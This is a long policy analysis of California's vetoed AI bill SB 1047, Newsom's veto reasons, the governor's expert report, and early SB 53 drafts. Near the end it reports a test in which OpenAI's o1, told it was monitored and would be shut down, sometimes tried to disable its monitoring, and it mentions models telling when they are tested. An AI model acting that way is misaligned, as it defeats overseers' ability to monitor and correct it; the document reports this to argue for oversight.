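The bill's best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with LeCun, who opposed the bill. On 7 August, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The other two signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

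Their letter emphasized that developers would not need a licence or a state agency's permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable if a catastrophe happened. This description was accurate, and it is hard to reconcile with the California Chamber of Commerce's prediction, in its *Floor Alert* (2024), of a "potentially devastating impact on the entire AI ecosystem".

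Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, wrote in a post reproduced by iSideWith that California "should probably pass" the bill. Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not formally endorse it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 70 academics and several large unions as supporters. It also counts "the California legislature" and "77% of California voters" as members of the coalition.

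The employees mattered because they could describe what happened inside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told reporters in a story LAist ran that Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval in 2022. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His claim about reporting is more plausible, because the bill would have protected employees who told the state about a dangerous model, but a small trial of a 2022 model would have fallen far below the bill's thresholds.

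Transformer found little support for opponents' frequent claim that the market leaders were using the bill to shut out smaller rivals. By the summer no big technology company had publicly backed the bill, and Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. A company may disagree with its trade group, but market leaders that wanted the bill as a barrier to competitors would probably not have let their own associations fight it.

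### Votes and polls

The bill lost few votes during the campaign. The Senate voted for it 32 to 1 in May and 30 to 9 in August, and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 16, probably because the Assembly lets members add their votes after the roll call.

Opinion polls gave very different answers depending on who paid for them and what they asked.

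| Sponsor | What respondents were asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation (earlier poll) | SB 1047, in the institute's own wording | 59% | 20% |
| The same institute, September | SB 1047, in wording agreed with a critic of the bill, with the arguments in random order | 62% | 25% |
| Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill | Requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks | 77% | Not cited by the sponsors |
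| California Chamber of Commerce | A law creating a new state agency that could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars | 28% | 46% |

The Chamber's question misdescribed SB 1047, since a small start-up does not spend $100 million on computing for one model. The 77 percent figure, by contrast, overstates support for the bill. Gandhi, an officer of Encode Justice, cited it as support for SB 1047 in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats, but it measured support for safety testing, which is a more appealing idea than a bill with organised opponents.

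The institute's September poll is the best evidence, because Dean Ball, a writer who opposed the bill, helped to draft the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, reported that 68 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans favoured it. He conceded that most respondents had hardly thought about the subject, so any of these polls would have been a limited guide to how much a veto would hurt the governor politically.

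### Should the law regulate uses instead of models?

Opponents most often objected that the bill regulated the wrong thing. In a joint letter asking for a veto, published by NetChoice (2024), they wrote that amendments could not fix the bill's basic fault, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, and that American regulation of technology had usually begun when a product reached consumers. The firm credited this freedom to experiment with part of the country's success.

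The Chamber of Commerce compared AI models to engines. It asked lawmakers to imagine requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it, and to pay automatically if somebody did. SB 1047 imposed a duty of reasonable care, with no such guarantee or automatic liability.

The objection is a good one for many harms once the exaggeration is removed. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants knows the job and the applicants, and can check the results for bias. The company that trained the model has none of this information, so a law on biased hiring should mainly govern the employer.

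The argument fails for the disasters SB 1047 covered, because in those cases the user is a criminal. A group that wants to release a pathogen already faces life imprisonment under federal law, and another rule about how it may use AI will not deter it. The developer can act earlier, by testing whether the model gives dangerous help and withholding that help. Andreessen Horowitz's list of existing crimes supports its case less than it seems to, because the laws on it all apply to the attacker and do not require developers to run such tests.

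Rules on uses can also burden more people than a rule on frontier models, since they apply to every hospital, bank and shop that adopts AI rather than to a handful of companies. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but warned after the veto that California was heading toward such rules, and pointed out that businesses contracting with the state already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz quoted him with approval and thought that opponents would come to miss the narrower bill.

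### Should California have left the matter to Congress?

OpenAI proposed that states could deal with bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centre construction, while the federal government handled biological, chemical and nuclear risks. It argued that only federal agencies had the necessary intelligence and expertise, and that everyone would be less protected if state agencies competed for the few available specialists.

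In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's Speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws when others in Congress wanted to override them. They wrote that SB 1047 was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They also praised parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections and new public reporting requirements.

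Wiener answered that Congress did not act. In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he told Lofgren that, apart from the ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi added that if Congress disliked a state law, it could override it by passing its own. A state law therefore left Congress free to legislate, and might even have prompted it to.

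OpenAI's own examples helped Wiener's case. The company listed three federal bills it had endorsed, none of which would have required it to do anything about the safety of its models. By OpenAI's description, one gave congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one trained workers and taught students about AI. The company also relied on President Biden's executive order and voluntary commitments. Wiener had warned founders at Y Combinator that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

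The argument for leaving regulation to the federal government is right about expertise. A state attorney general has no access to classified intelligence about weapons programmes and would have struggled to judge the quality of a test for dangerous biological knowledge. But this is a stronger reason for the state to borrow federal standards, as SB 1047 tried to do by making developers consider guidance from federal bodies, than for having no binding rule while Congress decides.

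### Would companies have left California?

In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. She noted that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Andreessen Horowitz named companies, including Tesla, HP and Apple, that had already moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states, and reported that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023.

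Meta stayed in Europe but held back a product there, which is a different decision from moving offices out of California. A California company would have gained from moving only if SB 1047 stopped applying to it afterward. Wiener and the four professors said the bill would still apply, because its duties covered every developer doing business in the state and no large AI company would give up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

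Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. The bill as it stood in July did not mention doing business in the state, and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. If the firm was right, the drafters should have added a sentence to prevent this. But the firm also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening commerce between states, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that developers could escape it by moving. It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which pork producers challenged a California law on the treatment of pigs. Several justices endorsed the test the firm relied on, but the producers lost.

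Past experience also makes a mass departure seem less likely. Wiener reminded the founders at Y Combinator that technology companies had predicted one over California's 2018 privacy law, and the industry stayed. The comparison is imperfect because a privacy law does not threaten to block a product's release.

Mowshowitz looked to share prices for evidence of whether investors expected the bill to hurt the industry. On 17 September, when Newsom criticised the bill in public, its chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting market Polymarket. Shares of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not visibly react, and they hardly moved on the first trading day after the veto. This test could not have detected a modest cost to companies worth trillions of dollars, or any harm to start-ups without traded shares. The result still makes it hard to believe that investors expected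 the bill to cripple the industry.

### How strong was the evidence of catastrophic risk?

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called the bill a product of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Lofgren argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, which the bill did not address. She and Eshoo wanted federal controls on the physical tools that people need to build a weapon.

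Wiener answered that the bill was one of about 30 AI bills still before the Legislature, several of which dealt with the harms she had listed. On the catastrophic risks, he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of mass destruction as a possible danger of their own models. He also quoted an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biology intensively and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Gandhi cited a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with basic website-hacking skills.

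This evidence showed that models were getting better at tasks that are steps toward a disaster, but not that anyone had come close to causing one, and nobody could produce evidence of that in 2024. The disagreement was about whether a legislature should act on a trend. Bengio and his co-signatories thought it should, and predicted that the mistake of rejecting the bill would become more evident "within a year". They also argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Compliance would have cost money even for a harmless model, which weakens that argument, but the cost would have been small compared with that of training, so the evidence did not have to be very strong to justify it.

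Controlling laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA is a sensible precaution against biological weapons, whatever a state does about AI. But it does not protect against an attack on a power grid, which requires only computers.

### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom took no public position on the bill during most of the campaign, but his remarks leaned against it. At a symposium on AI in May, he said that California had an obligation to lead and should listen to inventors such as Hinton who wanted regulation. But he warned that the state could put itself in a perilous position if it were to "over regulate" and "chase a shiny object".

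In September Newsom told the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that the bill had "created its own weather system". He said he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness", and he worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* also quoted an interview from that month in which he said the outcome for a bill like SB 1047 could depend on how persuasive the last person on the call was.

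### "A false sense of security"

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

The Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same argument five weeks earlier. In an alert to the Assembly, it called the bill "overly broad and too narrow" because it measured computing and cost rather than capability, and complained that cheaper models could continue to cause critical harms unchecked. Nothing shows that Newsom took the argument from the Chamber.

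His prediction about smaller models has come partly true. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the underlying model's final training run cost under $6 million, which excludes earlier experiments but is far below SB 1047's cost threshold. Specialised models have advanced too. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute in California reported using models trained on DNA to design working viruses. Those models took a small fraction of 10^26 operations to train.

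Neither case shows that a small model is as dangerous as the largest ones. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect people from the training data. The companies themselves first raised concerns about their flagship models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Outsiders cannot tell whether either model exceeded SB 1047's threshold, because neither company publishes how much computing power it used.

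Large models will most likely reach a dangerous ability first, and smaller ones will follow as developers learn to train more efficiently. One method is to train a small model on a large one's answers, which a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz expected to give small models the ability to cause havoc. In that case, a law on the largest models gives the public early warning of abilities that will later spread, but it cannot contain them for long.

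Newsom had also noticed a real defect. Only the Legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost test, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train until lawmakers passed another bill. This is a reason to amend the cost test or add a rule for specialised biological models, but it does not explain why the largest models should have no binding rules in the meantime. Newsom also offered no evidence that the public would have mistaken a law on a few models for protection against all of them.

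### Where a model is deployed

Newsom also argued that the bill ignored whether a system was used "in high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", he wrote, "so long as a large system deploys it". The Wall Street Journal illustrated the point by contrasting small models that help run electrical grids or handle medical records with large ones that answer customers' questions.

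The description of the bill is misleading. SB 1047 put no duties on a shop that used a large model to answer its customers. The developer had to assess the model before using or releasing it, but after that the bill did not regulate the model's individual functions, however basic. The bill's requirements were also stricter for more dangerous models.

Newsom was right that the bill did not address a small model making bad decisions in a hospital. Other laws can, and he wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He was in effect faulting SB 1047 for not covering risks that other laws were meant to cover.

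The argument also depends on a model staying in the setting where it is first deployed. A large model answering questions for a shop can usually also answer questions about chemistry. If the shop's staff or customers can get around its instructions, the low-risk setting provides little safety. The setting matters much less for a general model that anyone can reach through a website than for a specialised system that reads X-rays.

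### "An empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom's third argument was that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean measuring what successive models can do, estimating how fast their abilities are growing and basing legal requirements on the results.

Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than at a third or three times that figure, and the Legislature had no study of the question. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI scientists had helped to craft it. Their support shows that experts found the approach reasonable, but it does not replace measurements of where danger begins.

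A stronger reply is that the bill's test records and audits would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Without such a law, the companies hold most of the data and decide what to share. Newsom named two other sources of evidence, the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance and his own agencies' analyses of threats to infrastructure. On the day of the veto he also announced that Li and two other academics would help the state develop guardrails.

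Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren nevertheless praised the veto the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

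### What Newsom did not mention

Newsom summarised the bill's requirements as "certain safeguards and policies". He did not mention the shutdown capability or the duty of reasonable care, although opponents had attacked both all summer. He also did not discuss the yearly audits, the court orders that had worried Anthropic, the burden on open-weight developers or the risk that companies would leave. The only mechanism in the bill that he named was the Board of Frontier Models, and he did not criticise it.

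Newsom endorsed something close to the third main duty. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that "severe consequences for bad actors" must be "clear and enforceable". SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and would have let the state enforce them. He may have wanted a different kind of protocol, but he did not describe one. "Bad actors" could mean careless developers, whom SB 1047 would have penalised, or criminals who misuse a model, which is how the bill's opponents used the phrase.

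Newsom's veto message gave legislators little help in redrafting the bill. He objected to a cost threshold and wanted more evidence, but he did not say whether he would sign a bill with a shutdown duty or whether he opposed letting courts judge a developer's care.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener wrote that he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". He also mocked the veto message's conclusion that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Those two criticisms are compatible, because a rule can be too strict for harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But if Newsom believed both, he had reason to ask for a different test of which models the bill covered, and by Wiener's account the governor's office never did.

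### Lobbying and motive

Few people on either side believed that the bill's exemption for smaller models was the real reason for the veto. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had worried in September about the chilling effect on smaller developers and then vetoed the bill partly because it exempted smaller models. Pelosi thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", as if he had objected to regulating small companies. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, asked whether anybody in California believed that he had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough.

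The lobbying is well documented, since the companies' letters, the investors' website and the trade groups' alerts are all public. The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned on behalf of small companies while owning stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in World Labs, the start-up Li had recently founded.

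Supporters also lobbied hard. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including the actors Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal, signed a letter to Newsom. The sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September.

Newsom's motives are a matter of inference. Mowshowitz's explanations were worry about the industry, successful lobbying, and presidential ambitions. Piper wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists", and Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers game so fewer people would notice. None of them cited a document or a witness. Newsom had spoken against over-regulation since May, before most of the letters arrived, so he may have agreed with the industry from the start. His remark about the last person on the call suggests that he was still open to persuasion in September, but he did not say who that person was.

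## The governor's expert report, September 2024 to June 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. According to his office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), they would focus on "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Newsom had faulted the bill for lacking such an analysis. His office described guardrails for deploying AI, whereas two of SB 1047's three main duties began before training.

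One of the three, Fei-Fei Li, had argued against SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) called her a vocal opponent. The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither took a side on the bill in the statements Newsom's office published that day. Cuéllar wrote of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", and Chayes wanted to support innovation while "protecting from bad actors and grave harms".

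By December 2024 the task had narrowed, and *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) described a plan to review recent research on what frontier models could do and what risks they posed. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, invited comments, and released its final report on 17 June. The reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the professors' letter supporting SB 1047.

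Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They and their colleagues wrote that the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation" (p. 3), and instead offered eight principles for lawmakers.

### Evidence before harm

The group started from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio, which sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, faked sexual images, bias and privacy violations had already caused documented harm. For AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, the evidence was growing but unclear. Some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Nearly all the disasters SB 1047 covered fall into this uncertain category.

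During the campaign, Zoe Lofgren had objected that the bill lacked scientific evidence of such disasters. Bommasani and colleagues thought that legislators could act before anyone had been hurt. They pointed out on page 14 that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They also accepted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence. But harm from a nuclear weapon is easier to predict than harm from AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands AI models. The group itself wrote that the methods for evaluating models were immature.

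The report's main advice on weighing risks was to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. A chatbot adds almost no risk by repeating a method printed in any textbook, but it adds a good deal if it can work out why a novice's attempt to grow a pathogen failed and no website can.

SB 1047 had already used the idea of marginal risk, first in the February draft's test for hazardous capabilities and later in the final text's exclusion for publicly available information. The idea is therefore no reason for lawmakers to prefer a different kind of law. It also doesn't specify how much added risk is too much, or what a developer must do on finding it.

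### Tobacco, oil and "trust but verify"

The report bases most of its argument on three historical cases. One is the early internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The group concluded that flaws in an early design are hard to fix later, and wrote on page 17 that the chance to regulate AI well "may not remain open indefinitely".

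The tobacco history, on pages 18 to 20, is about companies that know more than the public. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Manufacturers confirmed it in their own research, but publicly stressed doubt and funded organisations that called for more study. When Congress acted, the companies lobbied successfully for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies similarly modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain.

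Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They noted that many had published safety frameworks, but said it was too early to know whether the companies would live up to them. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would rely on what developers know about their own models and outsiders would check the developers' claims.

The cigarette label was a disclosure rule, and the group considered it inadequate. The group wrote on page 19, "Transparency alone is insufficient", and called for independent verification. Verification would have exposed the tobacco companies' false statements much earlier, but it would not have made cigarettes safer. Smoking fell only to the extent that smokers and governments acted on what they learned.

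### What the group recommended

The group wanted developers to publish more about five subjects: where their training data came from, how they handled risks, how they protected model weights, how they tested models before release, and how people used the models afterwards. It relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani had led work on and which scored 14 developers in 2024 on what they disclosed. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures against risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. The index measures openness, so a company could score well and still be careless.

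On page 30, the group said the industry was so far from good practice that companies could reveal much more with little or no harm to trade secrets or security. This was its reply to the usual objection that disclosure gives away trade secrets or helps attackers. It considered general facts about risks safe to publish, but said details of a particular weakness should go first to those who can fix it.

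Many companies' terms of service prohibited the kind of testing that uncovers dangers, so an independent researcher who got a chatbot to give dangerous instructions and reported it could lose her account or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing in good faith, and the group supported one. A safe harbour would help outsiders examine released models, but it would not give them access to a company's internal test records, which SB 1047 would have let an auditor read. The group praised third-party assessment but did not specify whether the law should require every developer to pay for an audit.

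Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group suggested on page 29 of the report that lawmakers consider extending protection to a wider range of good-faith reports, and perhaps to contractors as well as employees.

The group proposed a reporting system for harm that appears after release, like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report, users could do so voluntarily, and the state would pass each report to the agency that knew the field, such as health officials for a medical chatbot. The group advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports miss the serious ones. It also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it.

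The report suggests on page 36 that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before sale and published a summary. This undercuts its other suggestions, because reports from the field matter most for problems that testing missed, and the exemption would excuse companies from reporting them.

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It wrote on page 39 that training computation "should not be used alone", since it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. However, it is easy to measure and available early, which makes it useful as an initial filter. The group thought test results and numbers of users were promising measures but not ready for use, and it advised lawmakers to make any threshold easy to revise or replace. It was critical of thresholds based on company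 size, such as the revenue test that SB 53 would later use, because a small firm can build an influential model, citing DeepSeek as an example.

In the same discussion, the group described SB 1047's threshold as $100 million in training costs and left out the 10^26 operations that the bill also required. Elsewhere, it described the bill as partly an attempt to make safety practices transparent. It never assessed the shutdown duty or the duty of reasonable care.

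### What the report contains on the vetoed duties

| Subject | Where it comes up | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Morris's failed attempts to stop his program (p. 16); a test in which a model tried to disable its monitoring (p. 21) | None |
| Duty of care | One sentence on a Colorado law, in a survey of state legislation (p. 9) | None |
| Liability | Courts fill the gap where there is no statute (p. 17); the tobacco lawsuits (pp. 18–20); companies with open, verified safety practices could face fewer or weaker lawsuits (pp. 20 and 28) | No new rule on who pays for harm |
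| Conditions before training | Early risk assessment helps to build in safety (p. 4); some duties are hard to impose before a developer knows that the law covers it (p. 38) | No requirement to meet before training starts |

The Colorado law concerns discrimination by automated systems, so even the one mention of a duty of care has little to do with catastrophes.

Bommasani and colleagues treated lawsuits mainly as the expensive result of having no better rules. They thought that publishing and verifying safety practices could reduce a company's liability, which is plausible under ordinary negligence law. They also mentioned on page 10 that policy could encourage insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand safer behaviour. They did not discuss the hardest legal question behind SB 1047, which was whether a terrorist's victims could recover damages from the developer of the AI model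 he used.

The group argued on page 38 that some measurements, such as test results and numbers of users, come too late for a developer to prepare. This is not an argument against duties that begin before training. A duty tied to computation, as in SB 1047, avoids the problem, as the group's remarks on the same page imply. If lawmakers replaced computation with the measures the group found most promising, they could not decide in advance who must prepare a shutdown capability or a protocol.

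### From the draft to the final version

The group's account of its revisions, on pages 43 and 44, lists no reversal of any recommendation. The largest addition was several paragraphs of new evidence about risk. The final version also gave more attention to models that companies use internally, constitutional limits on compelled disclosure and narrow definitions of reportable events. It strengthened the criticism of thresholds based only on computation and dealt more fully with the relationship between state and federal law, which had become urgent. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* noted that the report came out during federal efforts to restrict state AI laws. The tobacco chapter included a relevant warning, since weaker federal rules had overridden stricter state efforts.

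More than 60 people and organisations had commented on the draft. Academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. The working group summarised them without names, so outsiders cannot match most of the arguments to their sources. But the AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, posted its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

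Some commenters found the draft unfair to industry. They wrote that AI companies already published safety reports, tested their systems and released open-weight models, so tobacco and oil companies were poor comparisons. Others pointed to the cost of disclosure, asked for redactions or confidential filings, and doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. A few thought that poorly implemented guardrails could make things worse.

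Other commenters wanted the group to explain how published information would lead to accountability. They pointed out that outside evaluators lacked common standards and access to the models they were supposed to check. Some discussed red lines, limits that no developer may cross, which are closer to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases than anything the group proposed. The group acknowledged the risk of "transparency washing", disclosure that changes nothing. It recommended making the information public, so that journalists and researchers could use it, and having a plan for acting on it.

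Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, commented under their own names in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Gabriel Weil, had wanted SB 1047 to impose strict liability. He and Mackenzie Arnold argued that insurance complements clear liability but cannot replace it. They called safe harbours that limit developers' existing liability "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. The final report includes a footnote explaining that its safe harbour protects researchers and differs from proposals to protect developers, but the governor's group did not adopt the pair's case for liability.

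Much of the public reaction was favorable. CalMatters reported that the draft was earning praise. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure laws, called the draft "surprisingly promising" in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* and the final version a positive step in *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The coalition's approval is unsurprising, since much of the report concerns disclosure.

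### Was this the trajectory analysis Newsom asked for?

The report only partly addressed the pace of AI progress. It gave a few figures on growth, including a fourfold yearly increase in the computation used to train leading models. On the most important question, how fast abilities would advance, it repeated the finding that experts disagreed and that partial evidence supported slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress.

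On pages 12 and 13, the group collected warnings from the companies' own tests. In February 2025 OpenAI rated one of its systems as medium risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy. By April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test that measured knowledge rather than laboratory skill. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. There was also growing evidence that models could tell when they were being tested, which would make good results less reassuring.

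Together, these reports show that models were improving. The group did not put the results on a common scale, estimate a rate of improvement or project when models would reach a particular dangerous ability. It also did not examine whether danger begins near 10^26 operations, the figure whose basis Newsom had questioned. The group had only nine months, and the companies held most of the data.

Newsom had refused to sign a law without the missing evidence. His expert group concluded that California needed new rules to get it, and recommended disclosure, protected testing and incident reports.

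### Does the evidence count against conduct duties?

Bommasani and colleagues did not argue against a shutdown duty or a duty of care. Their examples of regulation that worked, on pages 22 and 23, are all rules about conduct, and none let an industry comply by publishing a plan of its own choosing. Regulators evaluate the safety of pesticides and can fine farmers who misuse them. Building codes set the height of a stair. American carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968, and by a federal estimate the belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the past four decades.

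The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as seeking to implement the report's recommendations. That is accurate for the bill's transparency rules, but the report did not give legislators reasons to leave out SB 1047's shutdown and reasonable-care duties.

However, the group's conditions for good regulation bear on those duties. On page 23 it wrote that technology can thrive under rules that align profit with safety, are "specific and prescriptive for a particular reason" and leave the product's main use intact. A duty of reasonable care does not meet the condition of being specific. Builders developed their precise standards through long trial and error, while AI developers in 2025 had no agreed way to measure whether a model was safe. An opponent of SB 1047 could reasonably have cited this page to argue for waiting until disclosure had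 shown which precautions work.

The group also described the downside of waiting. It cited the Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government, which estimated that cutting greenhouse gases would cost about 1 percent of world output a year and that inaction would cost 5 to 20 percent. In its discussion of seat belts, the group wrote that society has only a fraction of the time to deal with AI that it took to deal with cars.

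The shutdown duty comes closest to meeting the group's conditions. It is a definite requirement, and a developer can build the capability without changing what the model does for its users in ordinary use. The test on page 21 also gave the group a reason to support such a duty. Testers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and in 5 percent of cases it tried to disable the monitoring. The group used this and similar results to argue for closer oversight of models inside companies, including during training, but did not address whether developers should have to be able to shut them down.

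## How SB 53 was written and why the duties were left out, January to September 2025

No version of SB 53 contained a duty to be able to shut down a model or a duty to take reasonable care. Scott Wiener added disclosure duties to the bill in July 2025, after the governor's experts had reported, and weakened several of them in September, a week before the final votes. The reasons for the September changes are fairly well documented, but the reasons for leaving out the shutdown and reasonable-care duties have to be inferred, mostly from votes and dates.

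### A bill about whistleblowers

The bill Wiener introduced on 7 January only stated an intention to legislate on frontier models. At the end of February he replaced its text with two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047. One protected employees of frontier AI companies who report dangers, and the other set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The whistleblower rules applied to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing.

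Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill with a third group, the Secure AI Project. They argued that a company's researchers and engineers would probably be the first to notice a serious danger, but that their contracts often kept them from telling anyone. The bill's first committee, the Senate Governmental Organization Committee, had received no letters of opposition when its staff analysed the bill. The staff analysis quoted a statement in which Wiener's office accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI but gave no reason for leaving out the rest of SB 1047.

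The California Senate passed the whistleblower bill 37 to 0. Around the same time, on 22 May, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The US Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

### The disclosure duties of July

A week later, and three weeks after the governor's experts published their final report, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The 8 July text required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, a term taken from SB 1047, and a report on each new model they released. The report had to include the results of the developer's risk assessments, how long outside testers had access to the model, and any limits the developer had placed on what the testers could disclose.

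A clause in the July text of SB 53 required a developer whose release "would pose a catastrophic risk" to publish its reasons for going ahead. SB 1047 would have banned the release.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill on 16 July and approved it 10 to 0. Its amendments required developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to disclose when a model crossed one. They also required a yearly independent audit of whether each developer followed its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

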